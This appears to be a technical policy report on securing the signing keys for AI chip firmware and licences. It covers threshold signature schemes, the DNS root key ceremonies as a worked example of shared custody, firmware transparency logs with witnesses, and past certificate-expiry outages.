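| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |
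| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 0.09% |

A three-of-five scheme is harder to forge than a single holder's signature and less likely to fail to produce one when needed. Five of five is extremely hard to forge, but it would fail to produce a signature about 40% of the time. Adding holders while keeping the threshold k at a bare majority reduces both risks, but requires recruiting, equipping and supervising more people.

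A higher threshold suits the firmware key better than the licence key. If too few holders of the firmware key are available, a release is late, which usually matters little unless it fixes a serious flaw. A shortage of licence key holders is more serious on fail-closed chips, which stop once their allowances run out.

The risk also grows over time if nobody replaces the shares, because a thief can collect them one by one. If 5% is the annual risk for each holder, the chance that at least three of the five shares have leaked after five years is about 8%. Replacing the shares every year would reduce this to about 0.6%, provided that the holders erase the old ones and no thief stays in a holder's system to copy the new ones.

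### When holders fail together

These figures depend heavily on the holders being independent, which they rarely are in practice. If all five use the same model of HSM, and there is a 1% chance that it has a flaw that exposes every share, the risk of forgery rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. The holders would probably also run the same signing software, where a faulty random number generator could do as much damage.

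Placing holders in the same jurisdiction can cancel the benefit of splitting the key. If three of the five holders are in one country, and there is a 5% chance that its government orders them to sign, the risk of forgery is slightly over 5%, which is no better than with a single holder.

Holders in the same political bloc can act together to force a signature through or to block one. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a bloc with three holders can sign whatever it likes and block everything else. If two rival blocs have three holders each, a 4-of-6 rule stops either from signing alone, but either can block. The rivals may want that for changes to the rules, but for routine licences it would let each side switch off the other's chips during a dispute by refusing to sign.

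Counting independent groups is therefore more useful than counting holders. A designer could list everything that might affect several holders at once, such as a supplier, a court or an alliance, and check whether any one of these could affect at least k or n − k + 1 holders.

### Hash-based signatures are hard to share

Joint signing will be harder for chips that move to post-quantum signatures. An LMS signer has to keep track of which one-time keys it has used, and it can lose count when an old backup is restored. PQShield's *Deploying hash-based signatures with IETF guidance* warns that a disk may also lose the latest counter update if the power fails after the computer has sent the command to save it.

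A hash-based signing key is also mathematically hard to divide among several holders. Shamir's shares work with Schnorr because the parts add up to the whole, but a hash function scrambles its input, so hashes of the shares don't combine into a hash of the key. Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas showed in 2026 that, without special preparation, the holders have to compute the hash function jointly, which is very slow. Their result also covers SLH-DSA, the US standard for hash-based signatures that need no counter, and they advise against using it where someone may later want threshold signing.

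*Haystack* (Kelsey, Lucks and Lang, 2026) avoids this by preparing a large table in advance. Signing is then fast, and a one-time key is reused only if several holders make the same mistake. However, the scheme needs a trusted dealer and several gigabytes of shared data, and it supports only about 100 groups of signers. A 3-of-5 rule has 10 possible groups, and a 5-of-9 rule has 126.

### How far threshold ML-DSA has come

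ML-DSA resembles Schnorr more closely, since its signatures have the form z = y + cs. But its secrets are lists of small numbers, and the signer must discard any attempt in which z is too large, because that z could leak information about the key. A single signer discards several attempts in private, whereas the members of a group must agree to discard an attempt without showing it to each other. Shamir's multipliers make this harder because they can turn small shares into large numbers.

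Celi, del Pino and colleagues solved this for up to six holders in *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, using a method much like the scientists' padlocks. For a 3-of-5 rule, the key is the sum of ten small pieces, and each piece goes to three holders. Any three holders together have all ten pieces, while any two are missing exactly one. Each holder discards unsafe signing attempts before the others can see them. Standard ML-DSA verifiers accept the resulting signatures.

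In their tests, a 3-of-5 signing attempt took each holder about 2 milliseconds of computing and 74 kilobytes of messages. Four signers in Taipei, Virginia and London needed 0.75 seconds per attempt, and the settings are chosen to make at least half of attempts succeed. These figures are for the smallest version of ML-DSA. Caliptra uses the largest, which needed about three and a half times as much data in a 4-of-4 test. Either version would be fast enough for firmware. But the number of pieces grows as quickly as the number of padlocks, and with eight holders one attempt can take about 70 megabytes.

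The scheme can also divide an existing ML-DSA key. Celi and colleagues estimate that this reduces its security by 7 to 12 bits, which cuts the computation needed for an attack by a factor of at most about 4,000. That loss is tolerable for a strong key, but the original owner could still have kept a copy of the whole key.

Two other schemes support any number of holders, with different drawbacks:

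- Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, in *Quorus*, use general methods for computing on shared data. Each attempt takes 16 to 29 rounds of messages after the preparation, and a signature typically takes four or five attempts. They describe their prototype as unfit for production.
- Kao and Chang (2026), in *TALUS*, need only one or two rounds once the preparation is complete, but each signature leaks a little about the key. They therefore require a new key after about 16,000 signatures. Weekly firmware releases would never reach that limit. An authority that signed a separate weekly licence for each of 100,000 chips would reach it in little more than a day.

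Quorus and the version of TALUS without trusted hardware also require a majority of participants to be honest. To withstand two corrupt holders, at least five must take part. A group of exactly five would have the forgery risk of a 3-of-5 rule and the 41% blocking risk of a 5-of-5 rule. Celi and colleagues' scheme avoids this, so it looks like the best of the three for a small group of institutions.

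A group that wants joint control of a Caliptra chip should therefore choose ML-DSA over LMS when the factory sets the fuse. It would also have to split the elliptic-curve key among its members, because the chip requires both signatures.

Standards for splitting a signing key are still some way off. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited cryptographers to submit designs. By November, NIST had listed 60 preliminary entries, including FROST, Haystack and all three ML-DSA schemes, but had not confirmed deadlines for the full submissions. NIST plans to produce a report that may recommend further steps, rather than a standard. A chipmaker can already buy a certified HSM for an undivided key, but it would have to rely largely on its own judgement to choose a way of sharing an ML-DSA key.

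### Who the holders are, and whether they look

A signature requires a set number of shares, regardless of who holds them. Three agencies of one ministry count as three holders, as do three companies that depend on the same chipmaker for supplies. No protocol can test whether holders would refuse an improper request, because that depends on who appoints and pays them and what happens to them if they refuse.

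A valid signature does not show that anyone read the firmware. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message before signing it, but leave the method to each application. If all five holders approve the coordinator's requests automatically, the coordinator effectively controls the key.

Even careful holders may not stop a bad release. Suppose each of five holders has an independent 10% chance of spotting a hidden flaw and refuses to sign if they spot it. Blocking a 3-of-5 signature takes three refusals, which would happen only 0.86% of the time. If the holders agreed instead that one objection would halt signing until everyone had examined it, the chance of a halt would rise to 41%. But the rule would also let one obstructive holder delay every release, so it would need a time limit.

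## An operating example of shared custody: the root key of the domain name system

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as wikipedia.org into numeric addresses. Independent outsiders have helped to guard its root signing key since 2010, and anyone can watch recordings of them at work.

The root zone, a public list of the servers responsible for .org, .uk and every other top-level domain, is at the top of this system. The root key signs a short list of public keys. One of them belongs to the American company Verisign, which uses the matching private key to sign the root zone. The signed root zone authenticates the keys of .org, which authenticate those of wikipedia.org, and so on down. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can check this chain with a stored copy of the root's public key, which Arends (2026), in *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, calls the "single trust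 anchor". A thief who had the root's private key and could also intercept queries could forge a signed answer for any name.

### Who guards the key

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit in California, is responsible for the root key. An affiliate manages it under the older name IANA at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each site has HSMs that contain the key.

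Switching on one of these HSMs takes three of the seven "crypto officers" assigned to that site, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). Seven more people hold shares of a key that protects the backups, and any five can restore that key. None of these 21 people may work for IANA, ICANN or Verisign. They represent the internet's technical community and come from many countries. A post on the blog of LACNIC, the Latin American address registry, names four officers who attended in April 2025, including Ondřej Filip of the Czech domain registry.

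Each officer keeps a metal key to a safe-deposit box at the site, not a share of the root key. The box contains a credential, such as a smartcard, that helps to activate the HSM. IANA's public policy gives the PIN for every smartcard as 11223344, so the protection comes from controlling who can reach the cards.

This makes officers easy to replace. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, a list of past and planned events, shows that 10 of the 14 officer posts changed hands between August 2022 and November 2025. When an officer leaves, staff change the lock on the box or assign the successor a different one. The card stays in the building throughout, so staff have no old share to erase and resolvers need no update.

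The drawback is that ICANN's staff control the building. They have procedures for forcing open a safe or a box when a lock fails or an officer loses a key. If enough of them conspired, they could presumably remove three cards and use the published PIN. Cameras and damaged locks would make this hard to hide, but the officers can't physically stop ICANN from using the root key.

### One ceremony, step by step

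IANA normally holds four signing ceremonies a year. The 63rd took place in Culpeper on 12 November 2026 and signed the keys for the first quarter of 2027. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) gives the usual sequence:

1. Verisign sends a file of public keys for the coming quarter. IANA staff confirm its SHA-256 hash through a separate channel, such as a phone call.
2. The ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the ceremony room together, because neither may be there alone. They escort the officers and other visitors.
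3. One safe controller opens the safe that contains the HSM. A different controller opens the safe with the officers' boxes.
4. Each officer opens a box using two keys, the officer's own and a guard key that the administrator keeps.
5. The officers' credentials go into the HSM one at a time. After the third, it is ready to sign.
6. Staff load Verisign's file. Either a Verisign representative whom the participants know reads out the hash, or the signing software checks the file's link to the previous quarter's request.
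7. The HSM signs the keys. Staff export the result, switch off the HSM and return everything to the safes in sealed, numbered bags.

The file has nine sets of keys, each for about ten days, as Verisign explained in an article for CircleID (2023). The signatures overlap by at least five days, so a short delay in publishing the next set does no harm.

A signing ceremony needs at least nine people: the administrator, two internal witnesses, two safe controllers, three officers and a system administrator. Dividing the jobs among them limits the damage from most failures by any one person.

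| What one person might do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|
| An officer falls ill, loses a key or refuses to come | Any three of the seven officers are enough |
| A thief steals an officer's metal key | The box also needs the guard key, and the thief would have to get into the safe |
| A safe controller turns dishonest | Each controller knows the combination of only one safe and needs an escort to reach it |
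| The administrator tries to sign in secret | The administrator can't enter the room alone and doesn't know either combination |
| Someone substitutes a different file | The hash no longer matches the one Verisign confirmed |

IANA publishes the script for each ceremony in advance and the evidence afterwards. The page for *Root KSK Ceremony 63* includes an annotated script, footage from three cameras, the HSM's log and a copy of the signing computer's operating system. Outsiders can therefore check what the participants did and which software they used.

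### A stuck safe and a pandemic

IANA had planned its 40th ceremony for 12 February 2020 in El Segundo. The day before, staff found that the lock on one of the safes had failed. A locksmith drilled the safe open, and the ceremony took place on 16 February. Verisign didn't need the new signatures until 1 April, so the delay had no effect on users.

The pandemic was a harder test because the officers couldn't travel. On 7 April 2020 IANA changed its policy to allow signing further ahead, and on 23 April a ceremony produced signatures for nine months instead of three. Officers sent their metal keys to ICANN staff, who opened the boxes while the officers watched online. IANA did the same in February 2021, so it held only two ceremonies from April 2020 through August 2021.

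These arrangements kept the system running, but they weakened the quorum. Staff temporarily had both the cards and the means to reach them, and for nine months the officers had given up their chance to refuse. IANA stored the later signatures instead of handing them all to Verisign. Its current rules require executives at both organisations to consent before anyone signs that far ahead.

Losing the key altogether would leave much less time. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) assumes that staff would discover the loss at a ceremony, when Verisign would still have at least 33 days of signatures. IANA would have up to 48 hours to create and publish a replacement, and resolver operators must then get 30 days' notice to install it. Together these steps could take 32 days, leaving a margin of one day. Operators would also have to install the replacement by hand,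 because the automatic method works only if the old key can still sign.

### Changing the key

ICANN planned to replace the 2010 root key on 11 October 2017. Some resolvers had begun to report which root keys they trusted, and some of those listed only the old key. Verisign, writing for CircleID (2017), called the data a lower bound on the likely breakage and saw no urgent security reason to change the key. ICANN postponed the change by a year.

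Four days after the switch on 11 October 2018, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported only a few quickly resolved problems, far below the agreed threshold for reversing the change. The earlier delay was acceptable because nobody had stolen the old key, but a chipmaker responding to a theft could not wait a year for its customers to get ready.

In April 2023, shortly before IANA was due to generate the next root key, it learned that the maker of its HSMs was leaving the business. Those HSMs couldn't transfer a private key to another company's product. IANA generated the key anyway, then abandoned it and created another in April 2024 on HSMs from a different maker, Thales. Anyone choosing an HSM for a firmware key has reason to ask how the key could be moved to another maker's product, because abandoning a key is harder once its fingerprint is fused into chips.

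IANA published the 2024 key in January 2025, 21 months before the switch. Resolvers that follow the automatic procedure trust a new key after seeing it for 30 days. By July 2026, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send data on which keys they trust had accepted the 2024 key.

The officers also prepared for the switch to fail. The logs listed under IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, held in August 2026, show four alternative sets of signatures for the last quarter of the year. One set made the switch, one postponed it and two were for backing out. ICANN could therefore postpone the switch or back out in October without assembling the officers again.

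The switch took place on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the switch had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major outage but relayed one administrator's report of mail stuck on servers running older versions of Ubuntu. ICANN is due to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

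*ASUS missed the key* (Niiranen, 2026) describes a year-old ASUS router that trusted only the old key, even with the latest official firmware. It therefore rejected valid answers for some websites and for the servers that host Reddit's images. The router's owner had every reason to want the new key, but ASUS hadn't included it. ASUS had released that firmware in August 2026, more than a year and a half after IANA published the key. A volunteer-built alternative had included the key since February.

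Each of the first two root keys was used for signing for about eight years, although IANA's policy estimates five. The current key uses RSA-2048, but ICANN proposed in February 2026 to move to elliptic-curve signatures. Its *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) counts 12 public submissions on the idea. Domain Brief reports that ICANN intends to generate the new key in 2027 and retire the RSA one in 2029. That plan predates the December warnings about elliptic curves, so ICANN may have to revisit it.

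### Custody without authority

The crypto officers have no say over which domains exist. IANA's policy lets the root key sign only the root zone's list of keys, apart from a signature that proves possession of the key. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) describes a separate process for decisions about domains such as .org or .ru, in which IANA receives and checks each request and Verisign makes the change. Verisign then signs the altered zone with its own key, which the officers have already approved for the quarter.

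The US government used to have a role in this route. ICANN ran the root key "on behalf of the U.S. Department of Commerce" (DNSSEC Deployment, *Root zone KSK practice statement issued*, 2010). An agency of that department also had to authorise every change to the root zone before Verisign made it. In practice, the agency checked that ICANN had followed its procedures, and there is no public record of it using the power to remove a country's domain. Other governments still objected to one state having a veto. ICANN's contract with the department expired on 1 October 2016, which ended the agency's approval role. This changed authority over the root but not custody of the key, which stayed in the same HSMs in the same two buildings.

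On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains and shut down the root servers in Russia. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March, saying that ICANN was neutral and that the agreed policies didn't allow it to disconnect a country on its own.

ICANN's policy and its willingness to follow it protected .ru. The quorum played no part in that refusal. If ICANN and Verisign had both agreed, Verisign could have used an already valid key to sign a root zone without .ru. The officers could have protested only by boycotting later ceremonies, which would eventually have broken signature checks for every country.

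A chipmaker could easily copy this weakness. Outsiders might guard a root key that certifies an intermediate key once a quarter, while company staff use the intermediate key to sign firmware. The chipmaker could truthfully advertise shared custody even though the outsiders had no control over any release. The outsiders could restrain the chipmaker only if its releases needed their approval.

### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

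The root key shows that a group of outsiders can share custody for 16 years, keep working through illness, travel bans and turnover, and replace the key twice. But nobody has had much reason to fight over it. The officers sign a few public keys under a policy that hardly anyone disputes, and software can check almost everything about the file. A firmware release is far harder to inspect, and it might contain a rule that costs an approver's country billions of dollars.

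Nobody gains much by blocking a root signature either. An officer who refused would endanger the DNS at home as well as abroad, and five officers at each site would have to refuse before neither site had a quorum. With AI chips, a government could gain a great deal by withholding a signature if it wanted to stop a rival's chips or prevent a tighter limit on its own. The DNS officers are private individuals with no contract obliging them to serve. If states appointed the approvers, as some proposals for AI chips envisage, a government could order its approver to refuse.

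A resolver operator who relies on the root key can switch off signature checks and keep looking up names, with less protection against forgery. Niiranen found that bypassing the check restored the failed lookups. A chip owner would lack this option, because a licensed chip that let its owner switch off the checks would enforce nothing. The kind of missed key change that only inconvenienced an ASUS customer could therefore stop a data center.

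Signing in advance is the practice most worth copying. At a quarterly ceremony, an authority could sign 1.3 million licences, enough to give each of 100,000 chips 13 weekly licences. An HSM that made 1,000 signatures a second would need about 22 minutes. If a stuck safe or a cancelled flight then delayed a ceremony, no chips would stop. But whoever stored the licences could withhold them or release them early. Petrie's licences have no start date, so a chip could use one as soon as its owner received it. The key holders would need to choose who stores the licences almost as carefully as they chose each other.

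## Deployed public logs of signed software and firmware

IANA films its ceremonies and publishes the HSM's logs, so outsiders can learn of each official use of the root key. A firmware signature comes with no such record. Suppose a chipmaker signs two versions of the same release, one for all its customers and one for a single data center. Both pass the chip's check, and someone who examines the public version can't tell that the other exists.

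The secret version might include a way to switch off a rival's chips or drop the licence check for a favoured buyer. Attackers have used this kind of trick before. *Contour* (2017) cites Flame, malware that carried a fraudulent Microsoft signature and posed as a routine Windows update until researchers discovered it in 2012. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities “Honest or Bust” with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, warn that governments or criminals could coerce or bribe a vendor into signing a compromised update for particular users.

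A transparency log is a public list of signed items that the operator can add to but not otherwise change. Devices or their owners reject anything that isn't on the list, which makes secret versions hard to use. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and a log entry a "certificate of intent". For example, the test driver that lifted Nvidia's mining limit came from Nvidia, but Nvidia never meant to release that code.

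### How a Merkle tree log works

Most of these logs use a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses a whole list into one hash. For a log of eight releases, the operator proceeds as follows:

1. Hash each entry to get h₁ to h₈.
2. Hash the results in pairs, so that h₁ and h₂ give h₁₂, h₃ and h₄ give h₃₄, and so on.
3. Repeat with the new hashes to get h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈, then hash those two to get the root.
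4. Sign a checkpoint, which contains the number of entries and the root.

An inclusion proof shows that one item is in the log. For the third release, it consists of h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The checker hashes the release to get h₃, combines that with h₄ to get h₃₄, then with h₁₂ to get h₁₂₃₄, and then with h₅₆₇₈ to get the root. If this matches the root in the signed checkpoint, the release is in the log.

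A proof for a log of eight entries takes three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of one million entries takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The first version of Google's log of Android apps had 1,797,152 entries when it was archived in 2026, according to Google's *log details*, so a proof for that log takes at most 21 hashes.

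A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose a checker saved a checkpoint when the log had four entries and the root was h₁₂₃₄. The operator now supplies h₅₆₇₈, and the checker combines it with the old root and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had altered or deleted any of the first four entries, the two wouldn't match.

### Witnesses

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, one for the target and one for everyone else, each consistent with its own past. To prevent this "split view", outside witnesses record the latest checkpoint from each log. As transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, a witness countersigns a new checkpoint only after verifying that it is consistent with the last one. Users then require countersignatures from k of n witnesses.

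If only three of ten witnesses must sign, an operator could show one log to three honest witnesses and a different log to another three. With a threshold of seven, any two groups of signers share at least four members, so showing two different logs would require at least four dishonest witnesses. The number of witnesses can be much larger. A prototype by Syta and colleagues collected countersignatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds and combined them into one short signature.

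Monitors, not witnesses, read the log for entries that shouldn't be there. A company might run a monitor to look for releases under its name that it doesn't recognise.

There are still few independent witnesses. Custodians have installed 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small machines built for witnessing, but one Google team designed and operates the network. A page on Google's own witnesses lists only test and staging versions, with a production version in preparation. Fifteen devices from one maker offer less protection than 15 independent ones because a single flaw could affect them all, as it could with five key holders who use the same model of HSM.

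### What deployed logs have caught

The oldest large system is Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers began after hackers broke into the Dutch certification authority DigiNotar in 2011 and issued false certificates for Google's websites. Certification authorities submit each new website certificate to public logs. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to add the certificate soon, and Apple's rules for the logs it accepts allow at most 24 hours. Chrome and Safari reject certificates without such promises, and Firefox began to do so in February 2025.

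These logs exposed Symantec's improper google.com certificate in 2015, but a log only helps if somebody reads it and knows what to look for. The Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, which runs a public DNS service at that address. The earliest dated from February 2024. Windows trusted Fina, although Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not. The evidence was in public logs, but Cloudflare's own monitoring missed it, and outsiders raised the alarm in September 2025.

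Programmers use similar logs for software packages. The checksum database for the Go programming language records a digest of every public module. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) points out that an attacker who releases a malicious version therefore can't hide its entry in the log. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source projects, records signatures in a log called Rekor.

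In December 2024 attackers tampered with the build process of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library, and released versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency. The project's real build system produced the first malicious versions, so they had valid Sigstore records. The records didn't stop the attack, but they helped investigators trace it to the build system.

Sigstore released a redesigned log, Rekor v2, in October 2025. It serves the tree as static files, which are cheaper to host. Sigstore added witnesses on 10 November 2025, according to its *Releases*. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes how AICR, one of the company's software projects, records its signatures in Rekor v2 by default. AICR doesn't include Nvidia's GPU firmware.

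Google's log for Pixel phones is closer to the chip problem because it covers the operating system and firmware. For each factory image since the Pixel 6, Google publishes the build's name and a digest of the data the phone checks when it starts. Publishing an entry is a separate process from signing, according to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency*, so a thief with only the signing key couldn't add a false image to the log. The phone doesn't check its image against the log, so its owner has to connect it to a computer and run several programs, which few people will do.

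In May 2026 Google extended the idea to its Android apps and the system modules it updates separately. Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks* quotes Billy Lau, a Google security engineer, as saying that the company also wants to include outside developers. In *Binaries Under Doormats*, davek, a member of the Google team, argues that full coverage makes covert distribution "infeasible", even under a secret court order. That seems too strong while checking is optional, because a target who never checks won't find out. Google hasn't publicly reported catching a malicious release with either log.

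Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. In this design, a user's device automatically checks each server and sends data only if the server can prove it is running publicly logged software. Apple also promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, so that researchers can inspect it. A log cannot show whether anyone altered the hardware before installation, so Apple commissions quarterly outside audits of how it prepares the servers.

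In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centers, where it runs on Blackwell GPUs, as Nvidia confirmed. AI chips are therefore already used in a system that relies on a public log. But it is the user's device that enforces the log, by withholding its data from servers whose software isn't logged. The same model of GPU elsewhere will still run any firmware that Nvidia has signed, logged or not.

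### A log for AI chips

A similar system for AI chip firmware could work like this:

1. The chipmaker writes a manifest for each release, with the version number, a hash of the image, a reference to the exact source code and a list of build tools. For a policy update, the manifest contains the new settings in full.
2. It submits the manifest to one or more logs. Unplugged's copy of the Android source code describes a format that can carry proofs from several logs in different jurisdictions, so rival states could each run one.
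3. Each log issues a new checkpoint, and the witnesses verify and countersign it.
4. The chipmaker ships the firmware with its usual signature and a "proof bundle", which contains the manifest, the inclusion proof, the checkpoint and the countersignatures.
5. The chip or its owner checks the signatures, follows the proof to the root, and confirms that the image matches the hash in the manifest. If anything fails, the firmware doesn't run.
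6. The chipmaker, regulators and large owners monitor the logs for releases they can't explain.

Countersignatures add little data. Seven in Ed25519, the elliptic-curve format that many logs use, would add 448 bytes to the 640-byte proof. Ed25519 uses a 256-bit curve, the size that Valsorda suspects is weak, so a new chip should probably require post-quantum countersignatures instead. Seven of the ML-DSA signatures that Caliptra uses would take about 32 kilobytes, still small compared with a firmware image of many megabytes.

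ArmoredWitness devices already enforce nearly all of this. According to ArmoredWitness' *Transparency*, the updater takes firmware only from the log, and the operating system checks the proof bundle before installing anything. At each start, the bootloader checks the bundle of the operating system, which then checks the main program's bundle. A stored version number blocks older releases. The updater can't replace the bootloader, so no update can remove its check of the operating system.

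To avoid revealing how many chips each company owns, the licensing authority could build a Merkle tree of each day's licences and publish only the root and the total number of licences, rather than an entry for each one. For a batch of 100,000 licences, each owner would get an inclusion proof of at most 17 hashes. If chips required that proof, someone with a stolen licence key couldn't use the key without adding a batch to the log that the authority would notice.

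### Who should check, the chip or the owner?

Whether a chip owner would report a secret firmware version depends on whom it would hurt. Owners have good reason to look for firmware that could spy on or disable their chips, and they can hash the file and check it against the public log before installing it. But if the secret version removes a limit, the owner benefits from it and won't report it. That case requires a check by the chip itself or by someone the owner depends on.

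| | The chip checks | The owner checks |
|---|---|---|
| Secret firmware that harms the owner | The signer has to log it first | A careful owner refuses it |
| Secret firmware that frees the owner from a limit | The signer has to log it first | The owner installs it |
| Chips already sold | Needs a check in code that no update can remove | Possible as soon as the chipmaker publishes hashes |
| Log or witnesses out of action | No new firmware until they return | The owner can decide to go ahead |

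Adding the check to existing chips is difficult, as Google found when it built a demonstration on a small computer called the USB Armory. The developers couldn't change the read-only code, so they put the check in a later program, a shortcoming that Google's *USB Armory* notes. On a GPU, the holder of the firmware key could remove such a check as easily as a licence check.

*Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* (Möller, 2025) proposes moving the log check to the point where images are signed. The prototype is a small programmable HSM that signs an image only after verifying that a witnessed log already contains it. The chip receives an ordinary signature and needs no new code. The HSM derives its signing key partly from its list of trusted logs and witnesses, so anyone who relaxes that list gets a different key, whose signatures the chips won't accept.

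The prototype takes about 15 seconds to produce a signature, which is fast enough for firmware. It can produce P-256 signatures, one of the types that Jetson Thor accepts, but not the RSA signatures that Hopper and Blackwell need. The method suits only new chips, because the key has to be generated in the HSM; the chipmaker could have a copy of any older key. If outsiders watch the key being generated, this looks like the cheapest way to get most of the benefit of having the chip do the check.

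Anyone who checks attestation reports from chips already in the field could copy Apple's approach and also require proof that the firmware is in a log, but this would not cover a hidden cluster.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that a log detects misuse but doesn't prevent it, as *WAIT* (2021) notes of Certificate Transparency. A thief with the firmware key and access to the log could publish the hash of a forgery and run the forgery the same day. A chipmaker that issues one release a week would easily spot the extra entry, though. Fear of exposure should also deter a company or government that cares about its reputation, although a smuggler has less to lose.

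A waiting period would help prevent unauthorised updates. The chip could require a second set of countersignatures a week after the first, and the witnesses could refuse if the chipmaker disowned the release. In Syta and colleagues' design, witnesses can already withhold their signatures from statements that break a known policy. However, a waiting period would give witnesses the power to block updates, and it wouldn't help if the chipmaker itself acted in bad faith.

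A logged hash also doesn't reveal what closed firmware does. A chipmaker could log a single image containing code that acts only on chips with certain identity numbers. The log would then show that all customers received the same file, even though the file treated them differently. Reproducible builds help if an inspector can read the source code. ArmoredWitness publishes all of its source, and a monitoring program rebuilds every logged release to check that the hashes match. A GPU maker is unlikely to publish all of its source, but it could move as many rules as possible out of the firmware and into policy updates, which anyone can read.

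A chip with no network connection will accept an old release even if the chipmaker has since withdrawn it, because an inclusion proof never expires. Old data can also be used against monitors. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) describes an attacker who controls a monitor's sources and feeds it old checkpoints, so that it detects a malicious entry much later than it should. Under the *tlog witness* specification, witnesses date their countersignatures, so a monitor can detect that it has received nothing recent.

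A chip may have no clock it can trust, but its licences could supply recent checkpoints. Each weekly licence could include the latest checkpoint, a consistency proof from the previous one, and the minimum firmware version. The chip would then be at most about a week of computing time behind the log. An owner with a stolen licence key could keep the chip further behind by signing licences that contain old checkpoints, unless the chip also required fresh countersignatures from the witnesses.

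Finally, a chipmaker may need to fix a dangerous flaw before attackers learn about it, and publishing the source code at once would help them find it. The hash reveals little more than that an update exists, so the chipmaker can log it immediately and publish the rest later, as Apple does. Anyone can then check that the published image is the one the chips ran. But a 90-day delay gives a malicious release ample time to cause harm. A chipmaker could shorten the delay to perhaps two weeks and show the code to a few outside inspectors before release. A longer delay would add little safety, because attackers can often find the flaw by comparing the old and new images once customers have the update.

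## Outage records: what devices do when a key expires or its holder is unavailable

A licensed chip keeps working only as long as somebody keeps signing new licences. A flood, a cyberattack or an overlooked expiry date could prevent the signer from issuing them for days. The designer has to decide years earlier what the chip will do if that happens.

### Fail-open, fail-closed and the choices in between

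A device is fail-open if it keeps working when no valid authorization arrives, and fail-closed if it stops. Many electric locks on fire exits release in a power cut, for example, while a bank vault stays shut. Designers can also choose something in between. Without a new licence, an AI chip could:

- keep running normally for a grace period, say 14 days, and then stop
- run more slowly, as O'Gara and colleagues allow
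- run as before but accept no new firmware or settings
- fall back to a fixed set of permitted uses, such as work that needs no fast links to other chips (Petrie and Aarne's design also has fallback rules)

An owner who knows the rules can treat a 90-day licence with a 14-day grace period as a 104-day licence. The grace period is still useful if the chip warns the owner when it begins.

### Four expiries

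The best public evidence comes from expired certificates. A device that checks a certificate's expiry date will reject the key after that date, even if nobody has stolen it. Until the company delivers a replacement, its customers are in much the same position as if the signer were unavailable.

| Product | Expiry | What stopped | What kept working | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oculus Rift | 7 March 2018 | All the headset's software | The PC it was plugged into | About a day |
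| Firefox | 4 May 2019 | Almost all add-ons | The browser | Under 9 hours to ship, 6 to 12 more to reach most users |
| Chromecast (two models) | 9 March 2025 | Playing anything from Google's apps | The screensaver and some other companies' apps | 4 days to start the rollout, 8 to finish |
| Windows Secure Boot | 24 June to 19 October 2026 | New protections for the start-up process | The computer and its ordinary updates | Most PCs got replacements in advance |

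The Oculus Rift, a virtual-reality headset, failed closed when a certificate expired. GamesIndustry.biz's *Oculus Rifts stop working* (2018) reported that the headsets were unusable for most of a day. Oculus couldn't send out the repair as usual because the expired certificate also blocked its update system, according to Sophos (2018). PC Gamer's *Oculus has fixed the Rift outage that affected all users* (2018) reported that the company instead published a fix with instructions for owners and gave affected users $15 of store credit. An AI chip that has halted for lack of a licence should still be able to read a new licence and install signed firmware, or its maker could also be unable to send out a repair as usual.

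Firefox was fail-closed for add-ons, the small programs that extend the browser. Its developer, Mozilla, keeps a root key in an offline HSM and uses it every few years to certify the intermediate key behind nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) reports that when the intermediate certificate expired, the failures spread gradually because Firefox checks add-ons about once a day, at a different time for each user. Mozilla quickly released a stopgap that suspended the checks, making Firefox fail-open for users whose add-ons still worked.

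The full repair took longer, partly because an engineer had to drive to the secure site where Mozilla keeps the HSM. Staff then issued the wrong certificate a few times, and each attempt took an hour or two to test. The final certificate had the same name and public key as the expired one, so existing add-ons worked again without new signatures. Some users still lost data that their add-ons had stored.

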